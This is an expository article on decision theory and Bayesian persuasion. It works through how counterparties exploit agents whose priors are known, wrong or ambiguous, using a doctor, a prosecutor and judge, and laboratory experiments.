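# How counterparties exploit Bayesian agents whose priors are known or wrong

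## Bayesian agents, priors, and what it means to exploit them

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker that expresses its uncertainty as probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule when it sees new evidence, and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Economists and statisticians use it both as a model of how people choose and as a standard for how they should. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Because the agent always updates by the same rule, anyone who knows its prior can work out how it will respond to each piece of evidence. A counterparty, meaning anyone who gains by shaping the agent's evidence, options or data, can exploit this predictability.

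A medical test in Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of graduate lecture notes, makes a convenient example. One person in a hundred has a certain condition. The test comes back positive for 95% of people who have it and for 5% of people who don't. Those two figures are the likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines them with the prior:

$$P(\text{ill}\mid +)=\frac{P(+\mid\text{ill})\,P(\text{ill})}{P(+)}=\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.95\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.161$$

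Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 95 of them test positive, as do 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Most people who test positive are therefore healthy, even though an ill person is 19 times as likely to test positive as a healthy one.

Now suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat the patient. Treatment has a payoff of 4 if the patient is ill and −1 if the patient is healthy, while not treating has a payoff of 0. The expected payoff of treatment is positive only when the probability of illness exceeds 0.2. At 0.161 it is about −0.19, so the doctor does not treat.

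### Correct priors, wrong priors and misspecified models

This doctor's prior is correct, so a counterparty can exploit her only by predicting what she will do. Someone who knows her prior and payoffs can calculate that she will treat only if a result is at least 24.75 times as likely in the ill as in the healthy.

A wrong prior differs from the true frequencies but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the doctor puts the condition's frequency at 5% when it is really 1%. The same positive result now raises her probability that the patient has the condition to 0.5, and she treats. If she keeps records of confirmed cases, and never ruled out 1% altogether, the records will bring her estimate of the frequency down to 1% over time.

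More data doesn't help an agent with a misspecified model, because its hypotheses leave out the process that generates the data. Liang describes an agent who watches a stream of signals, each either *a* or *b*. Suppose the agent is certain that *a* turns up either 70% of the time (state A) or 30% of the time (state B), when in fact it turns up every time. If the agent starts from even odds, ten signals bring it to odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of A. Although it has never seen a *b*, it grows ever more confident that 30% of future signals will be *b*.

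Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data that come from another, explains where such an agent ends up. For a true distribution $p$ and a hypothesis $q$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here the divergence is 0.357 for state A and 1.204 for state B. Each new signal raises the logarithm of the agent's odds on A by the difference, 0.847. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, even if that hypothesis is a poor one. When the agent's own actions also affect the data, the corresponding resting point is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which appears in the example of the seller whose wrong model fits the data.

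### Harm and withheld value

There are two natural baselines for measuring how much an agent has lost to a counterparty. The default payoff is what the agent would get if the counterparty did nothing. The full-information payoff is what the agent would get if it knew the state of the world before choosing.

$$\text{harm}=\text{default payoff}-\text{actual payoff}$$

$$\text{value withheld}=\text{full-information payoff}-\text{actual payoff}$$

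All of these are averages at the true probabilities, whatever the agent believes. The doctor's results per 10,000 patients, 1% of whom are ill, look like this:

| Doctor's prior | No test | With the test | Full information | Harm | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 5% (wrong) | 0 | −115 | 400 | 115 | 515 |

The second doctor treats all 590 people who test positive. She gains 4 units on each of 95 and loses 1 on each of 495, for a net loss of 115, although she expected to gain 1,425. A company that makes the treatment could sell her 590 courses of it by giving her an accurate test for free.

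The zero in the first doctor's harm column is no accident. Write $\theta$ for the state of the world, $a$ for an action, $u$ for the payoff and $s$ for the message the agent receives. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

The left side is the expected payoff with the message and the right side is the expected payoff without it. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent can always ignore the message. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent never prefers to turn down free evidence, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson with earlier versions. The agent calculates both expectations from its own prior, so the second doctor can expect a gain and suffer a loss. The result also concerns a single choice in which nobody else changes their behaviour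 because the agent has learned something.

But the two sides of the inequality can be equal. The first doctor's test moves her beliefs sixteenfold and earns her nothing, because neither result changes what she does. In an example from Liang, an agent who thinks two states equally likely earns 1 for guessing the right one. An observation that is right three times in four raises the expected payoff to 3/4. A second, independent observation of the same quality leaves it at 3/4, because the agent keeps its first guess if the two observations agree, and they cancel out if they disagree.

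A counterparty that designs the evidence can arrange this on purpose, as the prosecutor in the next case does with a judge. But an agent's posteriors must average to its prior. Here, 590 patients at 0.161 and 9,410 at about 0.0005 average to 0.01. So if the agent's prior is correct, the counterparty can choose how widely the posteriors spread but can't shift their average.

### Agents that avoid unknown odds

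Both doctors could put a single number on the chance of illness. Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described a situation where many people won't. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball. Would you rather win 100 dollars if it is red, or if it is black? Would you rather win on "red or yellow", or on "black or yellow"? People very commonly pick red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second.

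No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first requires red to be more likely than black, while the chance of yellow cancels out of the second, which then requires black to be more likely than red. People who choose this way violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived the Bayesian agent in 1954. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some event, that shared payoff shouldn't affect the choice between them. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself was among the violators. Ellsberg's evidence came from informally questioning colleagues and acquaintances, but Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, cites later surveys that find the behaviour robust.

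Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Ellsberg attributed it to the ambiguity of the information, by which he meant its quantity, its reliability and how far different sources agree. He also pictured a subject wondering whether the experimenter had rigged the urn and asking "What other bets is he going to offer me?", which is a sensible question when there is a counterparty.

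Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known formal version in 1989. A maxmin agent holds a set of priors $C$ and ranks each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set:

$$V(a)=\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]$$

If the prize is worth 1, a bet on red has an expected payoff of 1/3 whatever the mix, while a bet on black could have one anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The agent scores each bet by its lowest expected payoff, so red scores 1/3 and black scores 0. "Black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3. The agent therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which are Ellsberg's choices. An agent that looked only at the worst single outcome would be indifferent among all four bets, since each can pay nothing.

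When evidence $E$ arrives, the most widely used procedure is to update every prior in the set separately:

$$C_E=\{\,p(\cdot\mid E) : p\in C\,\}$$

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) traces this procedure to Jean-Yves Jaffray in 1988. In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002), Pires showed that the procedure follows from a coherence condition linking the agent's preferences before and after the news.

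After a positive test, a maxmin doctor whose priors run from 1% to 5% holds posteriors from 0.161 to 0.5. Treatment has a negative expected payoff at the lower end, so she does not treat, and she avoids the 115 units of harm that the overconfident doctor suffered. But if the true rate is 5%, she passes up 1,425 units per 10,000 patients.

It also creates a weakness that the Bayesian agent lacks. Suppose the maxmin agent in the urn example has chosen "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3. A counterparty looks at the ball, announces truthfully whether it is yellow, and offers to swap the bet for "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the updated probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and that of black between 0 and 2/3, so the agent swaps. Whatever the announcement, the agent ends up with the equivalent of "red or yellow", the bet it ranked lower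 at the start. If all 60 unknown balls are black, its chance of winning has fallen from 2/3 to 1/3, even though the counterparty supplied only accurate information and an option to switch.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) works through a reversal of this type and cites Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's proof of when it can't happen. To rule it out, the set of priors must be "rectangular", which roughly means that any member's probabilities for the next piece of news can be combined with any other member's beliefs after it. Ellsberg's set is not rectangular. Accordingly, Bradley and Steele find in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's result about free evidence does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for them.

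The maxmin rule is extreme in giving the least favourable prior all the weight. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a milder alternative, in which the agent has a weight $\mu(p)$ for each candidate prior and a function $\varphi$ that expresses its attitude to not knowing which is right:

$$V(a)=\sum_{p}\mu(p)\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]\big)$$

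If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If it curves downwards, the agent dislikes options whose expected payoff varies a lot from prior to prior. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to "all 60 are black" and "all 60 are yellow", and $\varphi$ is the square root. It values a bet on black as much as a known 1/6 chance of winning, compared with 1/3 for the Bayesian and 0 for the maxmin agent. Klibanoff and colleagues treat maxmin as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion. Their version has the advantage of separating what the agent thinks possible from how much the uncertainty bothers it, whereas a larger maxmin set could reflect either.

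Both models assume that the truth is among the candidates. Formenti uses "misspecification" only for the concern that it isn't, and describes preferences that respond to this concern. The agent also considers distributions outside its set, but discounts them more the farther they are from the models it trusts, as measured by a statistical distance such as Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### What the Dutch book argument covers

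A standard argument for being Bayesian despite such losses is the Dutch book argument, which holds that an agent whose probabilities violate the rules of probability will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case, in which someone who believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51 will pay 1.02 dollars for two bets that together return exactly 1 dollar. A version with bets made at different times, attributed to David Lewis, supports updating by Bayes' rule. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works an example with three wagers. The agent thinks S has a 50% chance given E, but if it learns E it will move to 60%. A bookie buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a one-dollar bet on S that is void unless E happens, and sells it for 2 cents a side bet that pays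 10 cents if E happens. If E doesn't happen, the agent loses 2 cents. If E happens, the bookie sells the dollar bet back for 60 cents, so the agent loses 10 cents on that bet, gains 8 on the side bet, and again loses 2 overall.

Philosophers dispute how much this version proves. Gallow argues that it is invalid, and *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that the same style of reasoning supports the principle that one should already believe what one expects to believe later, even though that principle has compelling counterexamples.

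Even if the argument fully succeeds, it doesn't protect an agent from a wrong prior. It rules out only certain losses, by requiring the agent's probabilities to be consistent with one another, whether or not they are accurate. The doctor with the 5% prior updates flawlessly, and no bookie can build a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. But someone who knows the true rate is 1% can sell her, for 5 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if a random patient is ill, and make 4 cents on average each time.

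The amount at risk has no upper limit in principle. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) study a principal who knows how an agent updates but can't see the message it received, and who offers it a menu of gambles that it is free to refuse. If the agent's posterior overshoots the correct one after even one message, the principal can make the agent's expected loss arbitrarily large by raising the stakes. They show that with two states and two messages, a wrong prior always causes such an overshoot. The 5% doctor overshoots after a positive result, when her posterior is 0.5 instead of 0.161. Multiplying her payoffs by a thousand doesn't change her behaviour, but it raises her loss from 115 to 115,000.

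### What changes from case to case

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer's principal controls the bets, but other counterparties control other things. A prosecutor controls the evidence that reaches a judge, and a forecaster's opponent may control which data the forecaster sees. In some games feedback is what matters, because a player who never learns what an untried option would have yielded can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, where the player's beliefs are wrong but nothing they observe contradicts them.

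The cases also differ in whether the agent has a safe option, one whose expected payoff is the same under every prior it considers. This matters most to a maxmin agent. If its set of priors includes the true probabilities, any option it prefers to the safe one has at least as high an expected payoff under those probabilities, because it does even under the worst prior in the set. The maxmin doctor's safe option was to leave the patient alone, which was also her default. A judge who must convict or acquit, and who cares about getting it right, has no safe option.

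## A judge whose prior the prosecutor knows

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone who controls a rational agent's evidence can steer its choices even when the agent knows that is the aim. In their example, a judge must acquit or convict a defendant. She earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor earns 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both put the probability of guilt at 0.3, which for now is also the true frequency.

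The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. These choices make up a signal, a rule fixed in advance that gives the chance of each message in each state of the world. The law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge sees both the rule and the outcome.

With no investigation she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. An investigation that settled every case would make her right every time, but the prosecutor would get only 30% convictions. He does better with a cruder one that returns either "guilty" ($g$) or "innocent" ($i$):

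$$\pi(g\mid\text{guilty})=1,\qquad \pi(g\mid\text{innocent})=\tfrac{3}{7}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. The investigation flags all 300, along with 300 of the 700 innocent defendants. A flagged defendant is therefore guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent.

Out of 1,000 cases, the judge gets 300 convictions and 400 acquittals right. The evidence changes her verdict in 600 cases, but she is still right 70% of the time, the same as with no investigation. Her harm is therefore zero, and the value withheld is 0.3 per case.

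### Bayes plausibility and the concave closure

To see why 60% is the most the prosecutor can get, write $\mu_0$ for the prior probability of guilt, $\tau_s$ for the overall chance of message $s$, and $\mu_s$ for the judge's posterior after it. Bayes' rule gives $\mu_s=\pi(s\mid\text{guilty})\,\mu_0/\tau_s$, so

$$\sum_s \tau_s\,\mu_s=\mu_0\sum_s \pi(s\mid\text{guilty})=\mu_0$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, as the doctor's did, Bayes plausible, and they prove that Bayesian updating imposes no other restriction. Given any Bayes-plausible distribution, the prosecutor can build a signal that produces it by setting

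$$\pi(s\mid\omega)=\frac{\mu_s(\omega)\,\tau_s}{\mu_0(\omega)}$$

where $\omega$ is the state and $\mu_s(\omega)$ is the posterior probability of that state. He can therefore forget about subpoenas and choose the judge's posteriors directly. He wants a posterior of 0.5 as often as possible, and he pays for it with posteriors of 0. The average must be 0.3, so he can have 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. The formula then returns the signal above, since $0.5\times0.6/0.3=1$ and $0.5\times0.6/0.7=3/7$. No signal convicts more often. If the judge convicts with probability $c$, and only at posteriors of at least 0.5, the average posterior is at least $0.5c$, so $c$ can't exceed 0.6.

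The same reasoning works for other problems with the help of a graph. Plot the sender's expected payoff $v(\mu)$ against the receiver's belief $\mu$. For the prosecutor this is a step, 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on. By mixing two posteriors, a sender can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the graph. The best he can do at each prior is the concave closure $V$, the lowest concave function that never falls below $v$. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Here

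$$V(\mu)=\begin{cases}2\mu & \mu\le 0.5\\ 1 & \mu>0.5\end{cases}$$

and $V(0.3)=0.6$, whereas $v(0.3)=0$. A sender gains from persuasion exactly when $V(\mu_0)>v(\mu_0)$. If $v$ is itself concave, he should reveal nothing, and if it is convex he should reveal everything.

Few agents with a finite list of options are immune to persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender benefits whenever he has some information he would want to share and small changes in the receiver's belief wouldn't change her choice. With finitely many options, the second condition holds except at the rare priors where she is indifferent between two options.

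### Why the judge is indifferent when she convicts

If the judge strictly preferred to convict a flagged defendant, the prosecutor could flag a few more innocent people and she would still convict. He therefore flags innocent people until she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. When she acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor flags every guilty defendant to avoid losing a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both properties.

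The prosecutor does the judge no harm because she is indifferent in the flagged cases. She would do equally well by acquitting in those cases, and she acquits in the rest anyway, so she does as well as a judge who acquits everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favour, but this assumption makes little difference. If she acquitted at even odds, he could flag 299 innocent defendants instead of 300 and lose only one conviction in 1,000 cases.

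Under a stricter standard of proof, the judge convicts fewer people but is still no better off, by her own payoffs, than if she had acquitted everyone. Suppose she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor then flags only about 33 of the 700 innocent defendants, and convictions fall to 33.3%.

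### The prosecutor's commitment

The argument assumes that the prosecutor commits to the signal, so he can't distort or hide a result once he has it. If he could secretly rewrite reports, he would turn every "innocent" into "guilty", and the message would carry no information. The judge's belief in guilt would then stay at 0.3, and she would acquit everyone instead of convicting 60% of defendants.

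Kamenica and Gentzkow think it is reasonable in several settings to assume that the sender can commit. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the evidence against the accused anyway. Drug companies must submit the design of a trial to the regulator before they run it. The model also doesn't require full commitment, because the outcome is the same if the sender can conceal results but can't fake them. If the sender can't commit at all, the model still gives an upper limit on what the sender could gain from any form of communication.

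The argument also assumes that the prosecutor controls all the evidence, which is harder to defend. If an unexpected witness comes forward, *Brady* would oblige the prosecutor to report it. The judge convicts at exactly even odds, so even a slight further sign of innocence turns a conviction into an acquittal. Weak independent evidence can therefore be worth a good deal to her.

### When the judge's prior is wrong

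Now let the judge's prior be $q$, while 30% of defendants are still guilty. The prosecutor knows $q$, perhaps from her past rulings. (How a sender might discover a prior by experiment comes up with the platform that learns about its user.) He flags every guilty defendant and a share $x$ of the innocent. For the judge to convict, her posterior must reach one half:

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)x}\ge\frac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

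The true frequency of guilt doesn't appear in this formula. To design the best investigation the prosecutor has to know what the judge believes, and he doesn't have to know whether she is right. The truth decides only what happens next:

$$\text{convictions}=0.3+0.7\,\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad \text{accuracy}=0.3+0.7\left(1-\frac{q}{1-q}\right)=1-0.7\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

At $q=0.4$, the prosecutor flags two thirds of the innocent. Convictions rise to $0.3+0.7\times\tfrac23=76.7\%$, and the judge's accuracy falls to $1-0.7\times\tfrac23=53.3\%$, below the 70% she would have had with no investigation. At $q=0.2$, he can flag only a quarter of the innocent, and her accuracy rises to $1-0.7\times\tfrac14=82.5\%$.

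| Judge's prior | Innocents flagged | Convictions | Guilty among the convicted | Accuracy | Harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 37.8% | 79.4% | 92.2% | −22.2 |
| 0.2 | 25.0% | 47.5% | 63.2% | 82.5% | −12.5 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 42.9% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 76.7% | 39.1% | 53.3% | 16.7 |
| 0.45 | 81.8% | 87.3% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 27.3 |

Who gains therefore depends on the direction of the judge's error. If she thinks guilt is more common than it is, she accepts weak evidence, and the prosecutor supplies evidence only as strong as she requires. If she thinks guilt is rarer than it is, he has to run a better investigation. Only the number of innocent people she convicts varies, and each additional one raises the conviction rate and lowers her accuracy by the same amount, so the two rates always add up to 130%.

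Both effects depend on the prosecutor knowing the judge's prior. Suppose he wrongly takes it to be 0.3 and flags 3/7 of the innocent. A judge whose prior is 0.4 reaches a posterior of 0.61, convicts the same 60% of defendants as a judge with the correct prior would, and is right 70% of the time. Her error does her no harm unless he tailors the investigation to it. A judge whose prior is 0.2 reaches a posterior of only 0.37 and acquits everyone, so the prosecutor gets no convictions and she loses the advantage her scepticism would have given her if he had known her prior.

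The pattern does not hold at the extremes. A judge with a prior of 0.5 or more convicts by default, so the prosecutor investigates nothing and the judge is right 30% of the time. Her harm is zero, because she would be right just as often without the prosecutor. A judge with a prior of exactly 0 ignores all evidence, acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time, although a judge with a prior just above 0 is right almost 100% of the time.

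The judge with a prior of 0.4 doesn't expect the investigation to make her less accurate, because by her own reckoning she will be right 60% of the time with or without it. But she could discover that her prior is wrong by counting flags, even if she never learned who was guilty. She expects a flag in 80% of cases and gets one in 76.7%. Since she knows that innocent defendants get flagged two thirds of the time, she can solve for the true frequency of guilt, $(0.767-0.667)/(1-0.667)=0.3$. She would need several hundred cases to tell a gap that small from chance, so the prosecutor is safest with a judge who treats each case on its own.

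### Other ways to disagree about the prior

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study this situation in general. Sender and receiver openly disagree about how likely each state is, neither rules any state out, and both understand how the experiment works. Write $p^S$ and $p^R$ for their priors and $m^S$ and $m^R$ for their posteriors after the same message. Then

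$$m^R_\theta=\frac{m^S_\theta\,r_\theta}{\sum_{\theta'}m^S_{\theta'}\,r_{\theta'}},\qquad r_\theta=\frac{p^R_\theta}{p^S_\theta}$$

The formula doesn't depend on the experiment, so anyone who knows both priors and one posterior can calculate the other posterior. For example, when the judge's prior is 0.4, a flagged defendant is really guilty with probability 9/23. The ratios $r$ are 4/3 for guilt and 6/7 for innocence. Multiplying each state's probability by its ratio gives 12/23 for both, so the judge's posterior is one half.

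This mapping lets Alonso and Câmara reuse the concave closure. Disagreement changes how often the sender expects each belief to occur, but the mapping implies that it gives him no new ways to move beliefs. Alonso and Câmara also show that a sender with his own prior behaves like one who shares the receiver's prior but weights his payoff in each state by $p^S/p^R$. The prosecutor wants a conviction in both states, and no positive weights will change that, so his flag rate doesn't depend on the true frequency.

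In richer problems, a sender who could gain nothing under a shared prior can still exploit disagreement. Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so she expects a benefit of 1.1 and he expects 1.7. She expects to raise his average effort by running a pilot that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5. If it isn't, he thinks 2 far more likely than 1 and raises his effort to 1.83. She thinks this happens 90% of the time, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. If she revealed the benefit fully, she would expect an average of only 1.1.

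Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is correct. In their model, the bureaucrat's payoff is the benefit times his effort, minus half the square of his effort. If the politician's prior is correct, the bureaucrat averages 0.425 without the pilot and 0.342 with it. If his own prior is correct, the pilot can't lower his average payoff, for the reason Good gave.

They find that the sender has such an opportunity for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals the value he expects, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with the action and always responds to it. With only two states, the sender has less room to gain, because any message that makes one side more optimistic does the same to the other. For some conflicts of interest, the sender then does best by staying silent, whatever the priors.

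The judge was wrong about a single frequency. In *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2025) consider a receiver who knows how often each attribute occurs but misses the correlation between two of them. A company wants to continue a project only if it is profitable, but the consultant it hires wants the project to continue only if it is sustainable. The company knows that 30% of such projects are profitable and 35% are sustainable, but it treats the two as independent although they tend to coincide.

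| | True probability | What the company believes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable, loss-making | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| Unsustainable, profitable | 0.15 | 0.195 |
| Sustainable, loss-making | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Sustainable, profitable | 0.15 | 0.105 |

If the company had the true prior, the consultant would recommend continuing every sustainable project and a third of the profitable but unsustainable ones. Half the projects she recommended continuing would be profitable, just enough for the company to follow her advice. The company would make the right choice 70% of the time, the same as if it terminated everything, and the consultant would get the decision she wanted in 95% of cases.

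The naive company overestimates the conflict between profit and sustainability, so it needs more convincing. The consultant has to recommend 72% of the profitable but unsustainable projects. The company is now right 75.8% of the time, and the consultant gets her way in only 89.2% of cases. Like the sceptical judge, the company gains from a mistake that makes it harder to persuade.

The benefit disappears if profit and sustainability really conflict. If the two frequencies stay the same but only 6% of projects are both profitable and sustainable, rather than the 10.5% that independence would imply, the consultant's best plan is to recommend all the projects that are both, along with 43% of the sustainable loss-makers. The company follows her advice and is right 63.6% of the time, whereas it would have been right 70% of the time if it had terminated everything. Senkov and Kerman prove more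 generally that ignoring the link helps the receiver if and only if it makes him underestimate how often his interests and the sender's coincide.

### How people play the game

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) ran the prosecutor's game in a laboratory with 384 New York University undergraduates. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer drew one. The receiver earned 2 dollars for guessing its colour, and the sender earned 2 dollars whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first set the chance of each message for each colour, and the receiver saw these settings. In theory, the sender should send the red message always when the ball is red and half the time when it is blue.

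Fréchette and colleagues varied how binding the settings were. The message came from the public settings with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Otherwise it came from a private revision that the sender made after seeing the ball. In half the groups senders could send any message, and in the other half they could withhold the colour but not misreport it. Each subject kept one role for 25 paid rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

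Senders did use commitment. When they could send any message and their public settings were 80% binding, those settings were fairly informative, but their private revisions conveyed almost no information. Fréchette and colleagues measured informativeness as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. It was 0.43 for the public settings and 0.02 for the revisions. The overall correlation rose from 0.00 at 20% commitment to 0.32 at 80% and 0.34 at 100%, compared with theoretical predictions of 0, 0.50 and 0.50.

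The shortfall comes largely from a minority of senders who missed the point of commitment. In the 80% group, 46% of the strategies clustered around the theoretical one. In another 30%, the sender sent the red message whatever the ball's color, in public as well as in private, which tells the receiver nothing. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. Senders who ignore commitment reveal nothing if they can lie and everything if they can't. This also explains why the correlation was 0.77 under full commitment when misreporting was impossible, although the theory predicts 0.50 whether or not senders can misreport.

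In the last 15 rounds under full commitment, when senders could send any message, they chose on average to send the red message for 74% of red balls and 44% of blue ones, according to Fréchette and colleagues' 2017 slides. If every sender had done this, a red message would have meant a red ball only 46% of the time, and a Bayesian receiver would never have guessed red.

Receivers responded to the evidence less exactly than the judge does. In an extra version with two messages, reported in the *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022), they guessed red 57% of the time when the posterior was above one half and 11% when it was below. A Bayesian would have guessed red always in the first case and never in the second. The colour of the message also swayed receivers when it shouldn't have. At posteriors of at least one half, they guessed red 62% of the time after a red message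 and 38% after a blue one.

Individual participants were more consistent than these averages suggest. Nearly nine in ten made more than 80% of their guesses as if they had a personal cut-off for the probability of red, but the cut-offs varied widely. Only a quarter had cut-offs within five percentage points of the one a Bayesian's choices would have implied. Some of the others demanded too much evidence, much like a judge with a prior of 0.2, and some demanded too little, much like a judge with a prior of 0.4.

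A sender who faces such a mixture shouldn't aim for exactly even odds, because those odds won't persuade anyone even slightly sceptical. Fréchette and colleagues estimated that the best reply to their actual receivers had a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. A sender using it would send a red message for about 37% of blue balls instead of half, which gives all receivers better information, including the credulous.

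Another treatment, with 72 subjects, comes close to testing whether a sceptic gets better evidence. Fréchette and colleagues cut the reward for a correct guess of red to 67 cents, so that a receiver should guess red only when its probability is at least 3/4. This receiver needs evidence as strong as one with the original payoffs and a prior of 1/7 would need. The sender's best response is to send the red message for only one in six blue balls. The gap between the average posterior for red balls and for blue balls widened from 0.30 to 0.42, while the theory predicts a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Receivers who were harder to persuade therefore got better evidence, but the improvement was only about a third of what the theory predicts. Everyone in the experiment knew what was in the urn, so the result bears on a judge with a wrong prior only because raising the threshold for guessing red and lowering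 the prior both increase the strength of evidence a receiver needs.

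## A judge with a range of priors

A judge who isn't sure how common guilt is might consider every prior from 0.2 to 0.4 and decide by the maxmin rule. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty, as before, and that the prosecutor knows her range. The prosecutor still flags every guilty defendant and a share $x$ of the innocent. After a flag, she updates each prior separately. Her lowest posterior probability of guilt, $\mu_l$, comes from the prior of 0.2, and her highest, $\mu_h$, from the prior of 0.4. In the worst case, conviction is right with probability $\mu_l$ and acquittal with probability $1-\mu_h$, so she convicts if $\mu_l\ge 1-\mu_h$.

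Write $o_l$ and $o_h$ for the odds of guilt under the two extreme priors. Then $\mu_l=o_l/(o_l+x)$ and $1-\mu_h=x/(o_h+x)$, and the condition for convicting becomes

$$o_l(o_h+x)\ge x(o_l+x)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x\le\sqrt{o_l\,o_h}$$

The prosecutor can therefore flag a share of the innocent equal to the geometric mean of the two prior odds. Here the odds are 1/4 and 2/3, so $x=\sqrt{1/6}\approx0.408$. The judge convicts $0.3+0.7\times0.408=58.6\%$ of defendants and is right $1-0.7\times0.408=71.4\%$ of the time. The maxmin judge thus recovers 1.4 of the 30 percentage points of accuracy that the prosecutor withheld from a Bayesian judge with the correct prior.

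| Judge's priors | Innocents flagged | Convictions | Accuracy | Harm (points) | Accuracy of a Bayesian at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 21.8% | 45.3% | 84.7% | −14.7 | 82.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40.8% | 58.6% | 71.4% | −1.4 | 70.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | −6.7 | 70.0% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 65.5% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 15.8 | 53.3% |

All four ranges contain the true frequency, but the judge whose priors run from 0.3 to 0.5 is right only 54.2% of the time, well below her default of 70%. She does hardly better than a Bayesian who wrongly believes the frequency is 0.4. Under the maxmin rule, her lowest prior counts against conviction and her highest counts against acquittal. The two roughly cancel out, so the rule doesn't make her more cautious about convicting than about acquitting. Her accuracy falls below her default whenever the geometric mean of the odds at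 her lowest and highest priors exceeds the true odds, 3/7.

### When one verdict is safe

The result changes if the payoff from one verdict doesn't depend on guilt. Suppose the judge gets 0.5 for any acquittal, and still gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant and 0 for convicting an innocent one. Her highest prior no longer matters, because it only determined her worst-case payoff from acquittal. She convicts when $\mu_l\ge0.5$, which means $x\le o_l=0.25$. The prosecutor flags a quarter of the innocent and gets 47.5% of defendants convicted. The judge's average payoff is $0.3+0.525\times0.5=0.563$, compared with 0.5 if she acquitted everyone.

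With priors from 0.3 to 0.5, this judge would get exactly her default payoff, while a Bayesian with a prior of 0.4 would get only 0.417. So a maxmin judge with a safe acquittal has protection that the ordinary maxmin judge lacks, as long as her range contains the true prior. She acts like an agent who declines a bet, which also matters for the trader with a wrong prior.

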